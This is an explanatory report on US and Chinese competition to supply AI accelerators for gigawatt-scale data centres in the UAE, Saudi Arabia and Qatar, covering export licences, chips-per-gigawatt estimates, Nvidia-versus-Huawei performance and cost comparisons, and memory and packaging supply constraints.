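# US and Chinese competition to build gigawatt-scale AI computing in the Gulf, and the chip supply that constrains it

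## The Gulf buyers, the two suppliers and the hardware at stake

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and, more recently, Qatar plan some of the largest data centres for artificial intelligence outside the United States. The biggest would draw a gigawatt of electricity or more, about what a large nuclear reactor produces. The most expensive components are accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. No Gulf state makes them. They come from American or Chinese designers, and the US government decides which foreign buyers may have the American ones. The central question is therefore who can deliver hundreds of thousands of working accelerators to a foreign site within a few years.

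The Emirati firm G42 leads the 5-gigawatt UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* cites press reports that Washington would let the UAE buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, and gives the campus's eventual capacity as up to 2.5 million chips. At the reported rate, buying enough chips to fill it would take about five years. The number of chips per gigawatt is of the same order of magnitude in a smaller Saudi plan. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports up to 84 megawatts of computing capacity for about 27,000 chips, or roughly 320,000 per gigawatt.

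### The buyers

G42 is the UAE's national AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser and heads a group of sovereign funds reportedly worth $1.5 trillion, according to *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. G42 owns most of Khazna, the data-centre company building the campus. The first 1-gigawatt cluster there is Stargate UAE, which G42 plans with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank (some writers use that name for the whole site). MGX is an AI investment company that Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala, G42 and a state AI council created in March 2024, with an expected $100 billion in assets. It focuses largely on investments abroad, and was one of the first four equity funders of OpenAI's Stargate data centres in the United States.

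Saudi Arabia's equivalent is Humain, launched in May 2025 with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. It aims to have 6.6 gigawatts of computing capacity and handle 7 percent of the world's AI workloads by 2030, according to Chavez's *U.S. AI Statecraft* (2025). The kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, perhaps now jointly with the state oil company Aramco. *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a trade newsletter from Nexithon Technologies, reports that Aramco has a 49 percent stake. Humain is also seeking an initial $2.5 billion from local and foreign investors, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah.

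Qatar came later. Its national AI company, Qai, was installing accelerators with the local operator MEEZA by October 2026, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026). In November, Washington agreed to exports that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) described as worth "tens of billions of dollars". The remaining states have smaller roles. Bahrain has hosted an Amazon cloud region since 2019, Kuwait agreed in 2025 to host one for Microsoft, and Oman's sovereign fund bought into Elon Musk's xAI in 2024.

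These governments mostly offer what American AI companies struggle to get at home. The campus was to cover ten square miles of desert and run on nuclear, solar and gas power, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) adds that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. The single-site plan may be abandoned because of the war with Iran. Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026) relays a Reuters report that planners are redesigning the campus as smaller, scattered sites. Decisions also come quickly, because a project needs few approvals where one man chairs the AI company, advises on national security and oversees the sovereign funds.

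In return, they want income that does not depend on oil. Emirati strategists told CSIS that AI should supply 20 percent of non-oil GDP by 2031, and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, now presents AI services as a possible export business. They also want AI services for use at home. Saudi officials describe Humain's planned Nvidia cluster as a sovereign asset for training national models. Finally, they want global standing. In BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute compares this ambition to the place Gulf oil companies held in the last century's economy. The same report notes that the UAE has just over 10 million people and that the region has yet to produce a world-class AI company, gaps that money can fill only slowly.

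### The sellers

On the American side, Nvidia is the dominant designer of accelerators, and AMD is its main rival. US cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, buy accelerators in bulk and rent out computing time on them. Amazon also designs its own.

This gives American chips two routes into the Gulf. A Gulf company can buy and run them itself, as Humain intends to do with its Nvidia clusters, or an American company can run them in a building that a Gulf company owns, as Microsoft does inside G42's data centres. The second route is larger. Under the preliminary UAE terms that Chavez describes, 400,000 of the 500,000 chips a year would go to US firms and 100,000 to G42. Qatar's agreement covers 300,000 chips, of which up to 200,000 are for American-owned data centres, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). Even in Humain's 84-megawatt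 plan, 50 megawatts are for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Chips reported as being for the Gulf can therefore be owned by Americans, used by them, or both.

The region depends heavily on one supplier, Nvidia. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and then returned in late 2026, Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, asked how the upheaval would affect Gulf plans that amount to "a huge bet on Nvidia".

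Huawei leads the Chinese side with its Ascend accelerators. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent all run cloud businesses, and Huawei's has had a Riyadh data-centre region since 2023. Individual Ascend chips are weaker than Nvidia's best, so Huawei connects more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend processors by optical cable into one system. This uses extra electricity, and *The Geopolitics of AI Infrastructure* (Patel, 2025) describes the approach as trading power and optics for scale.

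Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese chips trailed Western ones about tenfold in raw speed in 2018 and have been closing the gap. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers both chip performance and estimated production capacity, and concludes that Huawei is not a rising competitor. Both findings can be true, because a chip's specifications can improve while its maker still produces too few. A buyer filling a gigawatt site has to consider both performance and supply.

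The dispute in Washington is largely about backfill, meaning a Chinese supplier taking a sale that the United States has refused or delayed. Huawei is already known in the Gulf. G42 used its equipment until American pressure made that awkward, and a company representative told CSIS that G42 had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. Microsoft staff said they watched some of it being removed, and although Microsoft has an interest in the matter, the removal seems well established. G42's break with Chinese investments is less convincing, because Bloomberg reported that its Chinese holdings passed to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees. The state telecoms company e& also went on working with Huawei. One senior official described decoupling as something for "that isolated part of our economy", which is probably a fair description of how limited it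 is.

### The hardware

An accelerator carries out thousands of multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor works through a few instructions at a time. Accelerators suit AI because a neural network, the mathematical structure inside today's models, consists mostly of very large tables of numbers to multiply together. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for computer graphics, and news reports use "GPU" and "AI chip" interchangeably.

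An AI chip can't use its full arithmetic speed if data reaches it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips beside the processor that supplies it with data. Nvidia's H100, its leading accelerator in 2023, has 80 gigabytes of HBM and can read 3.35 trillion bytes from it each second. To produce one fragment of a word for one user, a model with 70 billion learned numbers, stored at one byte each, requires the chip to read all 70 gigabytes. That takes about 21 thousandths of a second, so the chip can write at most 48 fragments a second for that user, however fast its arithmetic. Operators can partly offset this limit by serving many users from each read, but a chip with too little HBM, or slow HBM, still performs poorly.

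Advanced packaging mounts the processor and its HBM on a shared base, with wiring far finer than a circuit board allows. A company with good processors and memory still can't produce accelerators if packaging lines are full. The processors come from a foundry, a company that makes chips to others' designs. TSMC in Taiwan is the main foundry for Nvidia and AMD, while Huawei depends on SMIC in China. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes SMIC's yields, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work, as poor. It attributes them to an immature process, export controls and the large size of the Ascend chip.

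Comparing shipments of different chips takes a common unit. The H100-equivalent (H100e) divides a chip's peak operations per second by those of an H100:

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Both speeds must refer to the same number format, because chips run faster when they store each number in fewer bits. In 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia rates the older A100 at 312 trillion operations a second, the H100 at 989 trillion and each GPU in its GB300 systems at about 2,500 trillion. An A100 therefore counts as 0.32 H100e and a GB300 GPU as about 2.5.

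Mistakes in converting between chips are common and large. In November 2025 Microsoft announced US permission to ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s to the UAE, in the form of GB300s. If the company compared 16-bit speeds, that is about 19,000 H100e, or some 7,500 actual GB300s. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Deepens UAE AI Push with $15B Investment* reported this as 60,400 GB300s, about eight times too many. SiliconANGLE (2025) treated the A100s as H100s, overstating the computing power about threefold. The H100e unit also leaves out memory, networking and software, which affect how much of the peak speed a customer gets.

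Announcements often don't specify whether a power figure covers the whole site or only IT power, the electricity that servers and networking use, excluding cooling and losses. If a site uses 1.3 watts in total for every watt of IT power, a 1-gigawatt connection leaves about 770 megawatts for the computers. The May 2025 announcement, for instance, described the campus's 5 gigawatts only as "capacity for AI data centers".

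The hardware a buyer needs also depends on whether the chips are for training or inference. Training creates a model. Thousands of accelerators adjust the model's numbers over weeks or months and constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections and usually sit close together. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests. An operator can spread that work over many smaller groups of chips, and being near the customer helps. The UAE is pitching for inference when it cites nearby populations, while Saudi Arabia's national models need training. Weaker accelerators can do either job, but their disadvantage is likely to be greater in training, where one slow link delays the whole group.

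### Announced, licensed, delivered, running

A chip passes through four stages on its way to a Gulf customer, and press coverage often runs them together.

Announced chips are only planned. In May 2025, for example, Humain and Nvidia announced a first batch of 18,000 GB300s, but five months later Chavez found no public sign of a licence for them.

An export licence is the US Commerce Department's consent to ship a controlled item to a given country or buyer. Washington has changed the rules on who needs one several times. The most ambitious change, the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers of access (Rhodium Group, *Silent Saboteurs*, 2025) but has since been withdrawn. The Commerce Department approved licences for G42 and Humain in November 2025. They allow each company to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, according to Pietsch (2025) in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved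 by Commerce Department*, but don't oblige either to buy that many. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* attached security and reporting conditions.

The conditions are meant to prevent diversion, which means giving chips, or the use of them, to a party that the licence does not allow. Use is harder to police because, as the researcher Lennart Heim points out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, people can use an AI chip remotely from another country without having it themselves.

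Since July 2026, the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, can receive advanced chips without individual licences, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). This makes buying simpler, but it also means outsiders can no longer learn the number of chips from individual approvals.

Delivered chips are physically in the country. Microsoft's announcement distinguishes them unusually clearly from chips that were only approved. The company had already accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE and had permission to add the equivalent of 60,400 more.

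Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that AMD MI355X accelerators are in service through Humain. It also reports an announced target of up to 1 gigawatt by 2030.

A finished building fits none of the four stages. In December 2026 Khazna completed the campus's first two buildings, which have room for 200 megawatts of computing capacity. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the facility is entering commissioning, the testing that comes before normal operation. The buildings will consume 200 megawatts once they hold enough accelerators, although the headline of Nagraj's (2026) report on the completion, *UAE–US AI Campus*, says they will "generate" it.

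### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The United States extends its AI chip controls to the UAE and Saudi Arabia | ChinaTalk |
| April 2024 | Microsoft announces a $1.5 billion investment in G42 | Chavez |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Rhodium Group |
| 15 May 2025 | The US and UAE presidents unveil the 5-gigawatt campus | U.S. Department of Commerce |
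| 19 November 2025 | Washington approves chips for G42 and Humain | Pietsch |
| March 2026 | Iranian attacks damage two Amazon data centres in the UAE | Stan |
| 10 July 2026 | Washington drops individual licences for approved UAE buyers | Freifeld |
| September 2026 | AMD, Cisco and Humain announce AMD accelerators in service in Saudi Arabia | Evertiq |
| 23 November 2026 | Washington announces approval of 300,000 chips for Qatar | Morningstar |
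| December 2026 | Khazna completes the campus's first two buildings | Nagraj |

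## How many chips a gigawatt needs

One gigawatt of IT power can run roughly half a million of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators. The estimate takes two steps:

IT power = facility power ÷ overhead factor

Number of chips = IT power ÷ power per installed chip

The overhead factor accounts for cooling and electrical losses. The power per installed chip covers the accelerator and its share of the supporting CPUs, network equipment and storage.

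### Power per chip

A GB300 on its own draws up to 1.4 kilowatts, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Nvidia's main design for the chip is a rack, a cabinet that holds 72 GB300s, 36 ordinary processors and the switches that connect them. Lenovo, which sells a version of this rack, rates it at 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155. That is about 1.9 kilowatts per GB300, or 2.15 at peak. SemiAnalysis also publishes an "all-in" figure of 2.12 kilowatts, which already includes some cooling, so applying the overhead factor to it would count that cooling twice.

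Colossus 2, a working site in Memphis, Tennessee, gives similar numbers. It belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. *Colossus 2* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, cites a SpaceX stock-market filing that lists 110,000 GB300s on 220 megawatts, or 2 kilowatts each. Epoch interprets the 220 megawatts as the power of the servers alone. Epoch estimated the site's IT power in mid-2026 at 946 megawatts for about 440,000 chips (a quarter of them the slightly older GB200), or 2.15 kilowatts per chip.

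At 1.9 to 2.15 kilowatts each, a gigawatt of IT power is enough for 465,000 to 533,000 GB300s, in about 6,500 to 7,400 racks.

The number is lower if the gigawatt covers the whole site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses a default overhead factor of about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators. The average across the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks is 1.3. With factors of 1.2 to 1.4, a 1-gigawatt site would hold 330,000 to 445,000 GB300s. Most of the tracked sites are in the United States, so the right factor for a Gulf summer could be higher.

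These figures all refer to capacity. Data centres typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because some chips are idle or under maintenance, but the electrical equipment has to handle peak demand.

The same arithmetic is a useful check on the figures for the UAE–US AI Campus. Up to 2.5 million chips on 5 gigawatts is 2 kilowatts per chip. If the chips are GB300s, that leaves almost nothing for cooling, so the two figures are compatible only if the 5 gigawatts covers just the IT equipment. If it covers the whole site, the campus would hold closer to 1.7 to 2.2 million chips.

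### Gulf orders in megawatts

G42 and Humain may each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300. If one company bought only GB300s, its full allowance would need 66 to 75 megawatts of IT power, or about 80 to 105 megawatts with cooling and losses. The IT power alone is around 7 percent of a gigawatt, and roughly a third of the 200 megawatts in the Abu Dhabi campus's first two buildings.

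Humain separately plans to run about 27,000 Nvidia chips on up to 84 megawatts, which works out to 3.1 kilowatts per chip, well above the GB300 figure. If the 84 megawatts were IT power, they could supply 39,000 to 45,000 GB300s.

Cooling is probably the main reason for the difference. With an overhead factor of 1.4, a GB300 that needs 2.15 kilowatts of IT power draws about 3 kilowatts at the site level, which is close to Humain's figure. Calling the 84 megawatts "computing capacity" suggests that it excludes cooling, though announcements use such terms loosely. Humain may instead be planning for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, whose racks also hold 72 chips but probably draw more power. "Up to" 84 megawatts may also include spare capacity.

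This may also explain why the Saudi plan implies about 320,000 chips per gigawatt and the Emirati plan 500,000. The power figures in the two announcements may be measured at different points, so the Saudi buyer is not necessarily getting less computing from its electricity.

### The same gigawatt with Huawei chips

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, has Chinese accelerators providing 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts of IT power, or about 476 H100e per megawatt. The mid-2026 figures for Colossus 2, which uses Nvidia hardware, give 1,175 H100e per megawatt, about 2.5 times as much computing for the same electricity.

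Epoch estimated the Horinger figures from satellite images. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) identifies the cooling units on each building, then estimates how much heat they could remove and so how much power the computers could use. It excludes one of the campus's three zones because the buildings there had too few cooling towers for AI chips. The other two zones had four apparently complete buildings with room for 286 megawatts. Blurred, coloured traces of moving fan blades and water vapour above a cooling tower helped to show which buildings were running, and one of the four had yet to start.

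Epoch reduced its capacity estimate to match a report that about 76 percent of racks in the wider district were occupied. Cottier and Bye inferred which chips were used by comparing the buildings' opening dates with estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, each worth 0.76 H100e, and 8,000 of the weaker 910B.

At the same density, a gigawatt would hold about 665,000 Ascends and provide 476,000 H100e. A gigawatt of GB300s would provide about 1.2 million.

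The estimate is rough, and Cottier and Bye give a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e for the site. Even the top of that range, on 170 megawatts, would be about 830 H100e per megawatt, well below the ratio at Colossus 2. The ratio of chips to power is probably more reliable than the chip total. Epoch's figures for the individual buildings all fall between about 450 and 490 H100e per megawatt, which suggests that it estimated chips and power together. If so, errors in the two would largely cancel out in the ratio.

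G42 and Humain are each licensed to buy 35,000 GB300s. Either company's purchase would provide as much computing capacity as about 88,000 H100s, slightly more than all 113,000 Ascends running at Horinger, and would use less than half the power.

Cottier and Bye put Horinger at 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Colossus 2 has since grown to 1,475,000 H100e on 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's latest figures, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5 percent. Colossus 2 now has about 7 times Horinger's power and 2.5 times its computing per megawatt. Huawei could narrow the power gap with more buildings if it had the chips to fill them, but it would need better chips to narrow the gap in computing per megawatt. The Horinger building that had yet to start should add another 23,000 H100e around the end of December 2026.

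James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relayed a claim that the Chinese AI developer Z.ai had finished a much larger site, a 1-gigawatt data centre equipped only with Chinese chips, and had switched on part of it. According to the same article, Z.ai has several clusters of 10,000 chips. At Horinger's average of 1.5 kilowatts per chip, each cluster would need about 15 megawatts, so it would take more than 60 of them to use a gigawatt. Cottier and Bye searched widely for large Chinese AI sites, studied the leading candidates closely, and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The working part of Z.ai's site is therefore probably far smaller than a gigawatt, unless their search missed it.

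### How the number format changes the gap

Nvidia's lead depends on how many bits the chips use to store each number. A 16-bit format (FP16, or the similar BF16) can represent about 65,000 values, while a 4-bit format (FP4) can represent only 16. Shorter formats save memory but make each calculation less precise, and inference usually tolerates the lower precision better than training does.

Comparing chip speeds across different number formats can mislead. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) criticises a popular measure of Nvidia's progress for comparing 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones, which gives a growth rate nearly double the paper's own estimate.

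Huawei's newest accelerator is the Ascend 950. The 950DT version, due in the last quarter of 2026, is the closest match to the GB300. Epoch AI puts the 950DT at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the speed of an H100. The table compares Huawei's chips with the GB300, based on 2.15 kilowatts of IT power per GB300. Epoch's projection for a new Horinger building implies about 1.8 kilowatts per 950DT.

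| Measure | Nvidia GB300 | Huawei | Nvidia's lead per chip | Nvidia's lead per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | 2,500 | 750 (Ascend 910C) | 3.3× | 2.5× |
| 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | 5,000 | 1,000 (Ascend 950DT) | 5× | 4× |
| 4-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | 13,500–15,000 | 2,000 (Ascend 950DT) | 7× | 6× |
| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | 8 | 4 (Ascend 950DT) | 2× | 1.7× |

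The lower 4-bit figure for Nvidia comes from Epoch and the higher one from SemiAnalysis. Nvidia designed the GB300 to run 4-bit calculations three times as fast as 8-bit ones, while Huawei's chip runs them only twice as fast. The H100 has no 4-bit hardware, so 4-bit speeds can't be converted directly into H100e.

The H100e unit also makes Huawei's new chip, the 950DT, look worse than its old one, the 910C. Epoch rates the 950DT at about 0.5 H100e and the 910C at 0.76. It compares the 950DT with the H100 at 8-bit speeds, but it compares the 910C at 16-bit speeds because that chip cannot run 8-bit floating-point arithmetic directly. An H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so a 910C that had to run an 8-bit model at its 16-bit speed would be worth only 0.38 H100e.

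Epoch expects the planned building at Horinger to hold about 76,000 Ascend 950DTs in early 2028, adding 37,000 H100e on 135 megawatts, or 274 H100e per megawatt. That is far below the site's current 476, but the new chips have more memory bandwidth and can use smaller number formats, so customers running 8-bit or 4-bit models could well prefer them.

### When memory matters more than arithmetic

A model answers a request in two stages that use the chip differently. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, doing a lot of arithmetic for each byte read from memory. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and memory bandwidth usually limits its speed.

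With the 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section, a GB300 could generate at most 114 tokens a second for one user, and a 950DT about 57. That makes the GB300 twice as fast at this task, compared with five times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic. Its advantage grows when each read of the model from memory serves many users.

Huawei designed the two versions of its Ascend 950 around this difference. The 950PR has the same processor as the 950DT but slower memory, at 1.6 trillion bytes a second. Epoch thinks this memory is probably not HBM, which is scarce in China. The 950PR suits prefill, so Huawei can save its HBM for the 950DT.

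The H100e unit is a misleading measure of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on sales to China. The H20 counts as only about 0.15 H100e, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that it may be better than an H100 for inference, because Nvidia reduced its arithmetic speed and kept its memory fast.

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled about every 1.4 years, while memory size and bandwidth have taken more than three years to double. A lead of several years therefore gives a much smaller advantage in bandwidth than in arithmetic speed.

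### Software, networks and the next generation

Epoch cites a SemiAnalysis test in which one GB300 rack produced almost five times as much text per chip with one inference program as with another, at the same speed per user. That difference, from software alone, is as large as the GB300's lead over the 950DT in 8-bit performance.

Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. The Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch therefore expects Nvidia's real advantage to be larger than the difference in specifications. Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have a strong reason to improve CANN, so the software gap could narrow faster than the hardware gap.

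Huawei is more competitive in connecting chips. In a GB300 rack, each of the 72 chips can send 900 billion bytes a second to the others, but only about 100 billion to chips in other racks. The links in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 are slower, at 400 billion bytes a second, but they connect all 384 chips. A planned system would join 8,192 chips, although distant chips would share connections that could become congested. Such large groups could suit models that split their work among many specialised parts, called experts, because the experts can be spread across many chips. Epoch found too little evidence from working systems to conclude that Huawei's networking makes up for its weaker chips.

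Nvidia is already replacing the GB300 with Rubin, due in the second half of 2026. It says Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. Epoch expects Huawei's first chip close to the B200, which Nvidia introduced in late 2024, to be the Ascend 970 in late 2028. Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). A Gulf site that takes several years to fill would probably receive Rubin or its successors, which would make the gap per megawatt wider than the one calculated here.

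### Cost per gigawatt

Epoch puts the price of Nvidia's B300, the processor in GB300 systems, at roughly $40,000. Huawei's 950DT has no authoritative price, so Epoch assumes $20,000. At those prices, the accelerators for a gigawatt of IT power would cost about $20 billion from Nvidia and $11 billion from Huawei.

A gigawatt of Huawei's 950DTs costs less than a gigawatt of Nvidia's GB300s but provides much less computing power. Matching the GB300s' 8-bit performance would take about 2.3 million 950DTs, which would cost $47 billion and use 4 gigawatts. Epoch expects Huawei to make only 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types in 2026. Matching the GB300s' memory bandwidth would take 930,000 950DTs and 1.7 gigawatts, at about the same chip cost as Nvidia's. A Gulf state with cheap electricity could reasonably consider 950DTs for inference despite the extra power, if Huawei had enough to sell.

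Epoch's estimates of total construction cost come to about $38 million per megawatt at both Horinger and Colossus 2, and stay close to that figure at every stage of building. Epoch seems to have applied one standard rate to both sites, so the match is not evidence that Huawei's hardware costs as much as Nvidia's.

The figures below are for 1 gigawatt of IT power. The figures for a site that draws 1 gigawatt in total are lower by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4.

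| Supplier and chip | Chips per gigawatt | H100e per gigawatt | Approximate chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 465,000–533,000 | 1.2–1.3 million | $19–21 billion |
| Huawei Ascend 910C, with some 910B, as at Horinger | 665,000 | 476,000 | No reliable price |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 560,000 | 280,000 | $11 billion, at an assumed $20,000 each |

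## How American-designed chips are made and deployed abroad

Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, will use Nvidia's GB300s, according to Hancock. Nvidia designs the chips in California, and companies in Taiwan and South Korea make most of their important parts. In 2026 the longest waits in this supply chain were for memory and advanced packaging. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, finance chief Colette Kress told investors that supply would remain a bottleneck until at least early 2028.

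### Design and fabrication

Nvidia designs both the processor and the rack around it, and releases a new generation about once a year. Rubin began shipping in August 2026, and Rubin Ultra will follow in 2027 and Feynman in 2028 (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it has to compete for production capacity in other companies' plants for every generation.

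TSMC makes the processors, mostly in Taiwan. A wafer typically spends three months or more in the factory. The GB300 uses a 4-nanometre process, while Rubin uses a newer 3-nanometre one (the names mark generations of technology and no longer measure anything on the chip). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC was short of both 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre capacity late in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia and Apple had most of the available capacity. A Gulf buyer that switches its order from GB300s to Rubin therefore faces more competition for manufacturing capacity, although Nvidia, which orders from TSMC on its behalf, is one of TSMC's two most powerful customers.

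### Memory

Each GB300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM in eight stacks of 12 memory chips each. A gigawatt of computing, or about 500,000 GB300s, needs 4 million stacks, which contain 48 million memory chips. The three suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States.

HBM is made of stacked DRAM, the working memory in ordinary phones and computers, so each extra stack leaves less DRAM for everything else. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) traces shortages across several industries to AI demand for HBM. By August 2026, memory makers had reportedly finished much of their negotiation over 2027 capacity (Han, 2026, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*). SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expected 2027 to be the worst year of the shortage (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*).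 In October, the company was still forecasting a shortage until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

Memory makers' contracts are better evidence of a long shortage than their statements, because they profit when worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that SK Hynix has sold its DRAM and HBM through 2029 and that Micron has presold at least $150 billion of supply. Samsung has sold its HBM for 2027. Some buyers are signing five-year contracts and paying billions in advance. Howell also raises the possibility that this investment ends in overcapacity, which would help anyone filling a Gulf site around 2030 but not in 2027.

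A Gulf company that orders GB300s doesn't have to secure the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for them, because Nvidia buys it. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the three months to late July 2026, mostly for memory, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Supply Commitments Soar to $279B as Memory Costs Surge* (2026). A quarter later they had reached $390 billion, probably on the same measure, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), and few rivals could commit that much.

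Nvidia's customers will pay for some of the rising cost of memory. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, called memory pricing "extreme" and warned that the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, would fall from 75 percent to 71 or 72 percent by January 2027. Price rises take effect the following quarter, which starts around early February, so a Gulf buyer that signs late will probably pay more for the same rack.

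### Packaging

TSMC joins the finished processors and HBM on its advanced packaging lines. It calls its main method CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", and counts capacity in wafers, each of which carries several accelerators. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), citing Taiwan's TechNews, estimates capacity at 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. TSMC plans to reach 260,000 a month by 2028. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports industry talk of at least 200,000 a month in 2027.

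TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, nevertheless told investors in July that capacity was "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reported in May that more than 98 percent of packages already come out working, so improving the existing lines would hardly help and TSMC needs more of them. Equipment for new lines takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. A machine ordered in December 2026 would reach the factory between July and September 2027 at the earliest, and engineers would then have to install and test it.

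Doubling the number of wafers may not double the number of accelerators, because newer accelerators tend to be larger and fewer fit on each wafer.

Some customers are trying to package their chips without TSMC. AsiaAI.FYI names the packaging company Amkor and the Taiwanese foundry UMC as alternatives, and Intel offers a competing method called EMIB. These companies could shorten the wait for packaging by 2028, but not the wait for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which accelerators need wherever they are packaged.

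### From finished chip to working rack

Contract manufacturers put the accelerators into servers and racks. Three Taiwanese companies, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, do most of this work for Nvidia, at plants in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States. A GB300 rack weighs well over a tonne and needs power cables, network cables and pipes for liquid cooling. Manufacturers usually send such expensive equipment by air, once the exporter has US permission. G42 and Humain may each buy 35,000 GB300s, enough to fill about 490 racks per company.

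Installation is getting faster. Kerravala reports that the largest cloud companies took about a month to bring Rubin systems into production, half the time the previous generation required. A new operator in the Gulf would probably be slower, because those companies are the most experienced in the world and were starting with modest numbers of racks. Even at 20 racks a day, installing the roughly 7,000 racks in a gigawatt data center would take almost a year.

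Constructing the data center takes longer than any of the preceding steps. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August that customers often have to secure land, power and a building shell two or three years ahead. Khazna was quicker in Abu Dhabi, finishing the first two buildings about 19 months after the two presidents unveiled the campus, but their combined capacity is only 200 megawatts.

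Huang put the full cost of a gigawatt data centre at $60 billion, up from $30 billion about five years earlier. Nvidia could receive $40 billion of that for a site using Rubin chips. Epoch's figures imply a total of about $38 billion per gigawatt for sites with older chips. At Huang's figure, the whole 5-gigawatt campus would cost $300 billion.

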